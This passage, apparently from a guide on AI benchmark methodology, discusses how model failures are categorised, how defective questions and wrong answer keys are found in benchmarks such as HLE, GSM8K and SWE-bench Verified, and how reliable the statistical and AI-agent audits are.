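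Agreement also depends on what the raters have to decide. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators each reviewed failures in multi-agent systems and chose a primary category and the earliest step at which someone could have intervened. All three picked the same step in 74% of cases. Their agreement on the category had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 (Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters).

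### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

Reading failures by hand is slow, so Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the general taxonomy they built with it. The language model gpt-oss-120b analyzes and sorts the failures in four steps.

1. For each failure, it receives the item, the failed response, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the failed response against each requirement, and writes a short title for the first major error.
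2. It reads a batch of up to 500 titles, with the number of times each occurs, and proposes no more than 25 categories with descriptions.
3. It revises the categories as it reads further batches, then reviews the final list for overlaps and ambiguity.
4. It assigns each title to the single category that fits best. It can then repeat the process within a category to create subcategories.

Correct responses from other models are most useful when the reference answer is only a letter or number, because they show how to reach it. One item was to find all positive integer solutions of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The failed response had all three ordered solutions in its working but only one in its final answer, and the analysis classified this as an incomplete solution set.

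The analysis can also be wrong. A history question asked which Soviet decision best matched a Stalin speech about Russia's past defeats. The reference answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact, but the model chose the launch of Sputnik. The explanation in the published analysis is that the response "never mentions the Warsaw Pact", but the response discusses the pact and rejects it. The fourth step would not catch this error because it uses the titles without rechecking the responses.

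To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took results from 83 models on 35 datasets and sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, about 7,000 in total. ErrorMap sorted these into 17 categories. The most common were missing a required element (15.6%), misinterpreting the specification (11.5%) and logical reasoning errors (9.1%). These shares depend on the choice of datasets, 14 of which test whether models call software functions correctly. Weaker models also affect the shares more because they contribute more failures.

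All 17 categories describe faults in the model. The instructions are to name the skill the model failed to demonstrate, so there is no category for a wrong answer key. If gpt-oss-120b finds no error in a response, it can leave the title blank. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect this to remove most responses that were not really wrong, but an analyst looking for scoring errors would want to read those responses.

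### How well the automatic categories hold up

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared ErrorMap with the human labels for GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro. ErrorMap produced five categories, and the researchers found their distribution similar to the one the human annotators had reported. But this compares only category totals, which can match even when the two sets of labels disagree about which failures belong in each category. ErrorMap also had no "other" category, where the human annotators had put annotation and extraction errors.

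The analysis of MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, found that about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning and were more technical, such as computation errors, missing elements or counting mistakes. If this finding is correct, scores on these benchmarks partly measure something other than reasoning.

The 44% figure depends on how ErrorAtlas separates reasoning errors from computation errors. Computation errors make up 22% of all errors on the three benchmarks, and ErrorAtlas defines them broadly enough to include faulty derivations. In one of its examples, a model counted the regions formed by nine planes with a formula that did not apply to those planes. That could arguably be called a reasoning error. If all computation errors counted as reasoning errors, the 44% would fall to about 22%.

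The validation relied largely on another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model was given each failure with ErrorMap's analysis and accepted the analysis in 91% of cases on average. In a second test, it had to choose between ErrorMap's category and another picked at random, and it chose ErrorMap's in 92% of cases. Guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is often easy to reject. Neither test included labels from people who hadn't seen ErrorMap's answers.

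Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reran the first step with reworded instructions and inspected 100 of the resulting pairs of error titles by hand. In 45% of the pairs, one title covered part of the other, and in 30% the titles differed only in how specific they were. The remaining 25% named different errors. The categories were more stable than the titles when the instructions were reworded and the sample was enlarged, with precision and recall against the original list both at 88%. With a smaller model and half the original sample, recall fell to 52%.

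### How the order of tests changed the largest category

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, began with a similar aim but ended up investigating the method itself. The study was meant to measure Compositional Collapse, a failure in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models answered 22 mathematics problems, built from eight basic structures, in a total of eleven languages. Removing pipeline errors left 2,316 graded answers, of which 1,546 were wrong.

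A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each answer for evidence of three failure types: Collapse, Reasoning Drift (the early steps are right but a later mistake spreads), and broken formatting. A program then tested for each type in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and assigned the first one that matched. Anything else went into a residual category. Collapse came out as the most common failure in all twelve models.

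But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always both Collapse and Drift. A model that drops part of a problem late in its solution can easily fit both definitions. When Beesetty tested for Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the largest category in eleven of the twelve models. Four of them show the effect:

| Model | Largest category with Collapse tested first | Largest category with Drift tested first | Failures fitting more than one category |
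|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% | 38.7% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% | 72.3% |

The share of failures assigned to Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% across the six possible orders. The lower figure includes failures that showed only Collapse, and the higher one includes every failure with any sign of it. Both figures accurately count the judge's findings, but readers would get very different impressions depending on which one they saw.

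Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, was the only model whose largest category stayed the same. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or it may have interpreted its own answers more favourably. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement on the answer but not the category

Beesetty next asked native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, to review 179 answers. They saw the question, the reference answer and the model's response, but not the judge's verdict. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly about whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had identified an important detail and then dropped or misused it, and agreement on this was much lower, with a kappa of 0.093.

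| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the native speakers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 cases, or 50.7%. The judge used the label in 66.2% of cases and the native speakers in 36.6%, so they would agree 45.7% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

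Such a low value could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applied it badly. To find out which, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, kappa was 0.659 between the two groups of people, but no higher than 0.094 between either group and the judge. People could apply the category fairly consistently, at least when they had the same definition and example.

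The judge's instructions turned out to be the main problem. They differed from the human instructions in four ways:

- The judge's definition included details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human definition covered only details it had noticed.
- The judge had to search every answer for every type of failure, while the people answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had already marked wrong.
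- Only the people received an example.
- The judge had to grade against the reference answer.

Beesetty reran the same model with the human instructions. On the 106 cases where everyone gave a definite answer, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the kappa between the two groups of people. The experiment changed all four things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

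A second model judge would not have revealed the fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.348 with the first judge but at most 0.090 with either group of people. This weakens the case for validating a taxonomy with another model, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues largely did. However, Beesetty tested only one category on a narrow set of problems.

### How the disagreement exposed two bad translations

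The judge used the label Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers. To see whether this was a general bias in the judge, Beesetty checked which items were responsible and found that much of the gap came from one set of two problems. On those, the judge used the label 4.18 times as often as the native speakers, compared with 1.17 times on everything else.

The two problems asked what share of a group of puppies had spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", which makes all 702 of his puppies spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". The reference answer was still 801 out of 900, or 89%, but a model that read the translated text correctly would get 99 out of 900, or 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages.

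The judge classified many of these answers as reasoning failures. It labeled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese cases that people also reviewed as Collapse, while the two groups of native speakers applied that label to four and eight. One reviewer volunteered that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as having no spots because the question did not mention any. The results therefore counted a faulty item as a weakness of the models. Sorting failures by cause first should prevent this mistake.

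Beesetty had already run an automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation. It found other defects but missed this one because the missing words changed no numbers. The bad translations do not explain all the disagreement, since removing this set of problems raised kappa for the category only to 0.180.

### Four checks before comparing models

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares the frequency of a failure type across models:

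1. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
2. If a program assigns labels through ordered tests, run it again in a different order. If the largest category changes, report how many failures show each pattern at all.
3. Have people label a sample independently, and include the difficult cases.
4. If one rater uses a label much more often than another, find the items responsible before reporting the difference as a general rate.

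The first two need only the labels the analyst already has. They apply less directly to ErrorMap, which chooses one category without ordered tests. But ErrorMap also selects among several possible labels by recording only the first major error, so an analyst could rerun it with instructions to record every independent error.

The third check needs a broad sample. In Beesetty's early results, which covered six languages, the judge and the people used the label at nearly the same rate, 62.1% and 58.6%. The first reviewers to reply happened to cover the languages in which the models did best. Telling a bad category from a bad judge also takes at least two people per case. Without the second group, Beesetty would have blamed the category.

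### What a category count can support

A count that passes these checks can support a claim about how often a defined pattern occurs in a set of failures. If the failures were sampled at random, the claim also applies to the model's other failures on that benchmark, within sampling error. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, annotators classified 39% of the sampled failures as reasoning errors and 35% as knowledge errors. With only 120 cases, the 95% margin on the difference is about 15 percentage points either way, so the data do not show which type was more common among the model's failures overall.

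Comparisons between models should use the number of failures in each category per item attempted, as well as each category's share of the failures. Suppose one model fails 200 of 1,000 items and 40% of its failures are reasoning errors, while another fails 400 and 30% are reasoning errors. The first model has the larger share but makes fewer reasoning errors, 80 compared with 120. The models must also have had the same chance to make the error. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that agents can make some kinds of communication error only if they communicate. In Beesetty's study, only seven of the twelve models had to follow the strict output format, so their formatting errors are not comparable with the others'.

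Poor agreement on individual cases does not necessarily make a comparison between models wrong, because two raters may apply a label to different cases and still both find it more common in one model than another. Beesetty's sample had too few cases per model to test this. To rank models by a type of failure, an analyst therefore needs enough human labels for each model, which can take far more reading than validating the category.

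A count also does not show what would fix the failures. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish the categories researchers choose from the underlying ways a model fails, which nobody observes directly. They also point out that one fix can affect several categories. For example, letting a model run Python code can reduce errors in arithmetic, counting and unit conversion. To find out how many failures come from poor calculation, an analyst can rerun the same items several times with and without a working calculator and compare the pass rates.

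## Finding defective questions and wrong answer keys

The most reliable way to find unclear questions and wrong reference answers is to have experts work through every item, but that would take a long time for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Analysts therefore use statistics or AI models to flag suspicious items for experts to check.

### Four kinds of defect

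An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, but the benchmark credits only one. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives an example from AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. One prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, so the request is for a negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and scored better than models that understood it.

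*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wrong reference answer in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. The question is about speculative decoding, where a draft model proposes each word fragment and a target model accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is the target's probability for the fragment divided by the draft's, up to a maximum of 1. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the correct answer is exactly 1. The reference answer was "less than 1" because its author had included the effect of small numerical differences between hardware routines.

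Some questions leave out information that a model needs to reach the reference answer. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, that asks for the correlation between gene length and average expression. The program that produced the reference answer first discards genes whose expression values add up to less than 10. The question doesn't mention this step, so a model that follows the question as written may get a different number.

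Translation can make a good question defective. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) describes a science question in which machine translation into Icelandic turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson", so knowing about Pasteur no longer helps. In another question, all the answer options are places and the correct one is Turkey, but the Icelandic text uses the word for the bird.

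After correcting a reference answer, an analyst can rescore the saved outputs. Adding missing information to a question or fixing its translation changes what the models read, so the analyst has to run them again.

### Error rates in older benchmarks

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller reported label errors in ten popular machine-learning datasets. Later audits covered language-model benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.49% of the MMLU questions re-annotated for MMLU-Redux contained errors.

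Truong and colleagues studied 997 questions from GSM8K. Annotations in GSM8K-Platinum, a revised version of the benchmark, mark 88 of them (8.8%) as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, although Truong and colleagues elsewhere put the error rate at about 5%. Both figures exceed the estimate of under 2% by Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K. The revision was also incomplete, since an expert working with Truong and colleagues found 16 more invalid questions, counting those that the scorer graded wrongly.

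### Audits of current expert-level benchmarks

Harder benchmarks tend to be harder to check, because few people can confirm the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis, and judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. HLE's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify its accuracy. Scale AI, which helped create HLE, found an error rate of 18% in its own check.

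Zhai and colleagues audited all 2,500 HLE items. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the reference answer. Internal experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 items unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for items that looked repairable, and the internal experts settled on a final version of each, which produced 1,143 repaired items. The team classified the other 689 as uncertain.

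Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which the scorer ignores, so fewer than 1,143 items could have been marked wrongly. The published scores allow a better estimate. On text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on items with a corrected question or answer, and by 9.95 points on the whole benchmark. If its accuracy on the other items stayed the same, the corrected items make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only benchmark. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

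The uncertain items are not necessarily defective. Zhai and colleagues classified an item as uncertain if experts disagreed, if it needed knowledge the team lacked, or if its subject had no clear standard for checking answers. Among the items that failed the first check, 37% of mathematics answers and 38% of biology and medicine answers were wrong, while most physics and engineering answers were uncertain.

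This audit warrants caution because the auditors work at Alibaba, which develops some of the models they tested. They also used AI answers as evidence, so a mistake common to several models could have influenced a corrected reference answer, although experts made the final decisions.

FrontierMath, a set of advanced problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted, also contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. This share may be higher than the one from the AI-assisted review because it includes errors that were not fatal. Only twelve of the problems are public, so outsiders cannot check most of the corrections.

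### Flagging items by response pattern

Truong and colleagues look for defective items by analyzing the results of many models, without reading the questions. They build a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each item, and enter 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An expert then reviews the items with unusual patterns.

Their method starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its total or average score. This assumes that the total contains everything the results reveal about the model's ability, so that two models with the same total are equally able whichever items they passed. It also requires local independence, meaning that among models of equal ability, passing one item does not make passing another more or less likely. Together these assumptions lead to the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

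P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher passes 73% of the time.

Under the Rasch model, greater ability raises the chance of passing every item. Models that pass one item should therefore also tend to pass the others. In symbols, if X_j is the result on item j, the covariance Cov(X_j, X_k) between any two items cannot be negative. The total score S is the sum of all the items, so

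Cov(X_j, S) = Var(X_j) + the sum of Cov(X_j, X_k) over all other items k.

The variance Var(X_j) is positive whenever results on the item vary, and none of the other terms is negative, so an item's correlation with the total should be positive. If the correlation is negative, an assumption is false, the item or its scoring is defective, or chance produced the pattern.

In this invented example, six models take a 100-item benchmark. Only the three strongest pass item A, and only the three weakest pass item B.

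| Model | Total score | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

Item B's correlation with the total is −0.88. Subtracting the average from each column (0.5 for the item and 65 for the total), multiplying the differences row by row and adding the products gives −45. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(1.5 × 1,750) = 51.2, gives −0.88. Item A's correlation with the total is +0.88, and the correlation between the two items is −1.

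The reference answer for item B may contain a common mistake. Weaker models that make the same mistake would pass, while stronger models that answer correctly would fail. Correcting the reference answer would then swap the passes and fails in that column. But a scorer that rejects the stronger models' number format would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to read the item and the outputs.

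Chance could also produce it. If three of the six models passed an item at random, they would be the three weakest one time in 20. Such accidents are rarer with more models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because their flags became more accurate as the number and variety of models grew.

### How accurate the statistical flags were

Truong and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense, safety, Thai school exams and other subjects. They used results from 40 to 91 models for each. The researchers ranked the items by average tetrachoric correlation, an estimate of how closely the abilities behind two pass-or-fail results are related. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. The highest precision on any benchmark was 84%, with flaws confirmed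 in 42 of the 50 items.

These flaws include scoring errors as well as bad questions and wrong answers. In a separate review of the first 100 GSM8K questions, people judged about 30 invalid. About 28 of those had scoring errors, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong reference answer. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain about 15 invalid questions, so an analyst should compare the statistics' precision with that of a random sample before crediting them.

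The statistics also missed defects. Truong and colleagues tried three measures on GSM8K. Each found some invalid questions quickly and then slowed down, and the measures flagged different questions. Reviewing questions flagged by any measure uncovered more defects than reviewing only those flagged by all three, but experts had to read more valid questions.

### Defects the statistics miss and sound items they flag

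If every model fails an item, or every model passes it, its scores don't vary and its correlation with anything else is undefined. The method therefore cannot flag items that nobody can pass as written, which are among the most important to find. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) handles these separately by sending every question that no model solved back to its author for another review.

Models' stated confidence can help find defective items. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the question or answer in some HLE items, GPT-5.2's calibration error on those items (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28. A confident answer that the scorer rejects is therefore a reason to check the reference answer, though models can also be confidently wrong.

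A sound item can look defective if it tests a different ability from the rest of the benchmark. Suppose nearly all the items test mathematics but one also requires good Thai. If the models with the best Thai are weaker at mathematics, they will pass this item while models that are better at mathematics fail it, and its correlation with the total score may be negative. Removing it would make the benchmark more uniform but eliminate its only test of Thai. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations can occur without any defect when a benchmark measures several abilities.

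The method also relies on the total score being roughly right. If a faulty parser lowers a strong model's marks on many items, that model's total will be too low, which can make other items look suspicious.

The newest benchmarks may have too few results. A public matrix for HLE from the Stanford AIMS Lab has 19 models and 1,792 items, but only 39% of the cells contain a result. That is about seven results per item, far fewer than Truong and colleagues recommend.

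### Inspecting items with AI agents

Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, uses AI agents to read the items themselves. One agent downloads the benchmark's code and data, works out what counts as a single task, and records where to find each task's instructions, reference solution, tests and environment. These records have a standard format, so a second agent can use the same procedure for a multiple-choice question as for a software task.

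The second agent, the auditor, opens the files and looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the evaluation, including the reference answer. For each fault, it reports the severity, the file that contains the evidence, the likely effect on results and a suggested repair. It rates severity by estimating whether most of five experienced people in the field would reliably produce an answer that the scorer accepts if given only the prompt.

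- Severity 0 means they could, or that they would fail only because the task is difficult.
- Severity 1, a minor issue, means a competent person could work out what the task requires with some effort, but might choose another reasonable reading that the scorer rejects.
- Severity 2, a major issue, means that no amount of expertise would fill the gap, or that the scorer checks something other than what the task asks for.

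In static mode, the auditor reads only the materials that define the task. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task and the resulting test output, which can reveal a missing program or a tool that fails without warning. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, the share of tasks marked as having major issues was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode. On average, static mode labeled as major only 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found.

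The main audit used static mode and Claude Opus 4.7. It covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major issues in 8,819 tasks (25.7%). Another 15.1% had only minor issues.

| Domain | Tasks audited | Major issues | Only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
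| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |

In mathematics, 65% of the issues concerned the instructions, since a numerical answer is easy to grade once the question is clear. In safety and alignment, where open-ended responses often need a model judge or a detailed marking guide, 51% concerned the evaluation.

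Rates also varied widely within a domain. The auditor flagged major issues in 5 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, but in 137 of the 500 questions (27.4%) it sampled from HLE. The HLE rate is close to the 26% implied by Zhai and colleagues' repairs, but the two audits may have flagged different questions.

### Comparing the auditor with known defects

A fair test of an auditor needs a list of real defects that someone else found. Wang and colleagues used three such lists. The first came from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had proposed repairs without seeing the audit. The other two came from Tu and colleagues, who built BenchGuard, an AI auditor that checks whether a task's instructions, reference program, scoring script and environment are consistent.

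Recall is the share of known issues that Auto Benchmark Audit found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a known issue. The first figure in each cell includes only findings that identified the same underlying problem, and the second also includes partial matches.

| Benchmark | Known issues | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% / 81.0% | 58.3% / 70.8% |
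| BixBench | 24 | 62.5% / 79.2% | 50.0% / 71.4% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% / 91.7% | 40.7% / 51.9% |

The ScienceAgentBench result is the least independent. BenchGuard's audit found those 12 issues before the benchmark's authors confirmed them, so the list favours defects that an AI auditor can find. The BixBench issues are a better test because they come from revisions by human experts. BenchGuard found 13 of those 24 issues with its best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 with the same model.

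BenchGuard found more issues when Tu and colleagues combined five models, which together matched 20 of the 24 BixBench issues. Auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15. The models also produced 383 findings for experts to read, many of them probably duplicates. The expert reviewers had missed that one reference program discards two samples the question never mentions, but all five models flagged it.

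That example also shows why the precision figures in the table are probably too low. When the auditor reports a real defect that is missing from the list, the report is counted as a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore checked 56 major findings from the static audit by hand. They confirmed 73% as fully correct and 91% as at least partly correct.

### What the precision implies for the 25.7%

The 25.7% is the share of tasks that the auditor flagged, so it includes false alarms. If each flagged task had one finding and 73% of the findings were right, the share with a confirmed major issue would be 0.257 × 0.73, or 18.8%. Counting partly correct findings as right raises this to 23.4%. With only 56 findings checked, the 73% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the 18.8% estimate could be from 16% to 22%.

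Other considerations raise the estimate. The flagged tasks had an average of 1.6 major findings each, and a task is defective if even one of its findings is right. The auditor also misses defects. If it finds only two thirds of them, as on Terminal-Bench 2, 18.8% would correspond to about 28% of tasks. That calculation is rough because the two-thirds figure was measured on a different benchmark, with an older model and in trajectory mode.

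The checked findings also came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and the auditor's precision may be lower on others. In three less prominent ones, ClinBench, BenchmarkCards and PrefCleanBench, the auditor flagged 507 of 516 tasks. Such uniform results could come from one real fault that affects every task, or from an incorrect assumption in the audit about how the benchmark works. Reading a few of those tasks would probably show which explanation is correct.

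The audit covered all of GPQA Diamond but only 200 of more than a million items in another benchmark, so the 25.7% figure applies only to the tasks it examined. Serious defects appear common among those tasks, perhaps affecting a fifth to a quarter of them, but the evidence does not justify deleting every flagged task. If the precision measured by hand holds for all 8,819 flagged tasks, between about 800 and 2,400 of them would have no confirmed major issue, depending on whether partly correct findings count as confirmed.

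### Translated and synthetic items

Benchmarks in less widely spoken languages often consist of machine translations or questions generated by a language model. Ingimundarson and colleagues checked samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. The "severely flawed" label covered wrong answers and very poor translations.

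Uncorrected machine translations were the most flawed. None of the three researchers found a valid item among 250 from the Icelandic HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fewer than 10% of 28 sampled items from the Icelandic MMLU were valid. By contrast, a sample of 109 items from WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted for Iceland, contained no severely flawed items.

Two Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, differed greatly in quality even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated both. In the worse version, 20% of sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. One of its questions consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times in a row. In the other version, 55% of sampled items were valid and 7% were severely flawed.

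Generated items can be fluent but wrong. MultiWikiQA is a set of questions that a model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Paid reviewers rated the fluency of its Icelandic text about 2.68 out of 3 on average, but Ingimundarson and colleagues later judged fewer than half of their sample valid. One question uses an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal but asks for the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, whom the article never mentions, and the reference answer is Salvör's parents.

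A rule for generating test items can also produce defective ones. ScaLA, a grammar test, makes ungrammatical sentences by deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words. In one Icelandic example, deleting the word for "bill" after "this" leaves a grammatical sentence, but the answer key still labels it ungrammatical. The procedure had been checked only on a sample of Danish.

The percentages are less certain than the examples. The researchers often knew which items came from machine translation, which may have made them harsher, and they sometimes disagreed about how serious a flaw was. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 on a kappa-like scale. It was lowest on HellaSwag, where they disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed. Some flaws are language errors that a model could still answer correctly despite, and the study did not measure how the flaws affected scores.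 However, Beesetty's mistranslated puppy problems showed that a few missing words can make every model fail.

### When a flag needs an expert

A flagged item needs expert review unless a non-specialist can confirm the defect from the item's own materials. Anyone can see that a question refers to a missing photograph or repeats one word 399 times. A specialist has to judge whether a chemistry answer is wrong, or whether a biologist would know to discard certain samples. A translated item needs review by a fluent speaker of the language, and often by a subject expert too.

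Experts checking an answer key should answer each question before seeing the reference answer, so that it does not influence them. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict how a given character would act, used this procedure on 176 items with three experts who had not helped build the benchmark. All three matched the reference on 157 items, and two of the three matched it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and upheld every reference answer, but could see the references and may have been inclined to accept them.

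The person who wrote a question can explain what it was meant to ask, but should not be its only reviewer. Tu and colleagues suggest that question writers overlook missing information because the choices in their own solutions seem obvious to them. But outside experts can overcorrect. In one BixBench revision, they required the answer to be a decimal and not a percentage, although the scorer already accepted both.

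At least two experts should independently agree on the defect before anyone changes a reference answer or removes an item. If they disagree, the analyst can follow Zhai and colleagues and mark the item as uncertain, with a note on the expertise needed to settle it.

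## Checking software tests for rejected correct solutions and accepted faulty ones

A programming task usually has many correct solutions, so a coding benchmark cannot grade a program against an answer key. Most run automated tests on the model's code and count the task as solved if every test passes. These tests may reject a correct program because they check for details it doesn't need, or accept a faulty one because they miss its faults.

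### How a bug report becomes a task with hidden tests

The creators of SWE-bench, released in 2023, built its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. They looked for issues (bug reports or feature requests) that developers had already resolved with a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review and then merge. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

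1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. The scorer runs one set of tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. It also runs a second set that passes both before and after the human fix, to check that the model has not broken anything else.
4. The model passes the task only if every test in both sets passes.

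The scorer runs tests on the model's code rather than comparing it with the human fix, which is the reference solution. These tests usually come from the same pull request as the fix, so the developer who wrote them knew the names of the new functions, the wording of the new messages and which other problems the change addressed. The model has only the issue and the old code to work from. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, developers write such tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem.

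OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reported that one function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden tests require a deprecation warning whose exact wording is not in the issue, so a model could deal with the problem sensibly and still fail.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such tasks. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. According to the SWE-bench website, they checked that the descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable.

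### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

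In 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), the reviewers found flaws serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or programmer. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 26 (18.8%), they checked for functions that were not in the task description. The remaining seven flawed tasks (5.1%) had other problems.

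One of the overly strict tests concerns pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A companion program, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. If a model reads the type hints correctly but gives its helper another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. The recorded failure therefore doesn't show whether the diagrams were correct.

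A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows the other main flaw. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is always a solution, but according to the issue, the function misses it. For example, the function should return 0 for a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, since 289 is 17 × 17. The original pull request also resolved two other issues that are not in the task description. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for those two.

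### What 82 flawed tasks imply for the other 362

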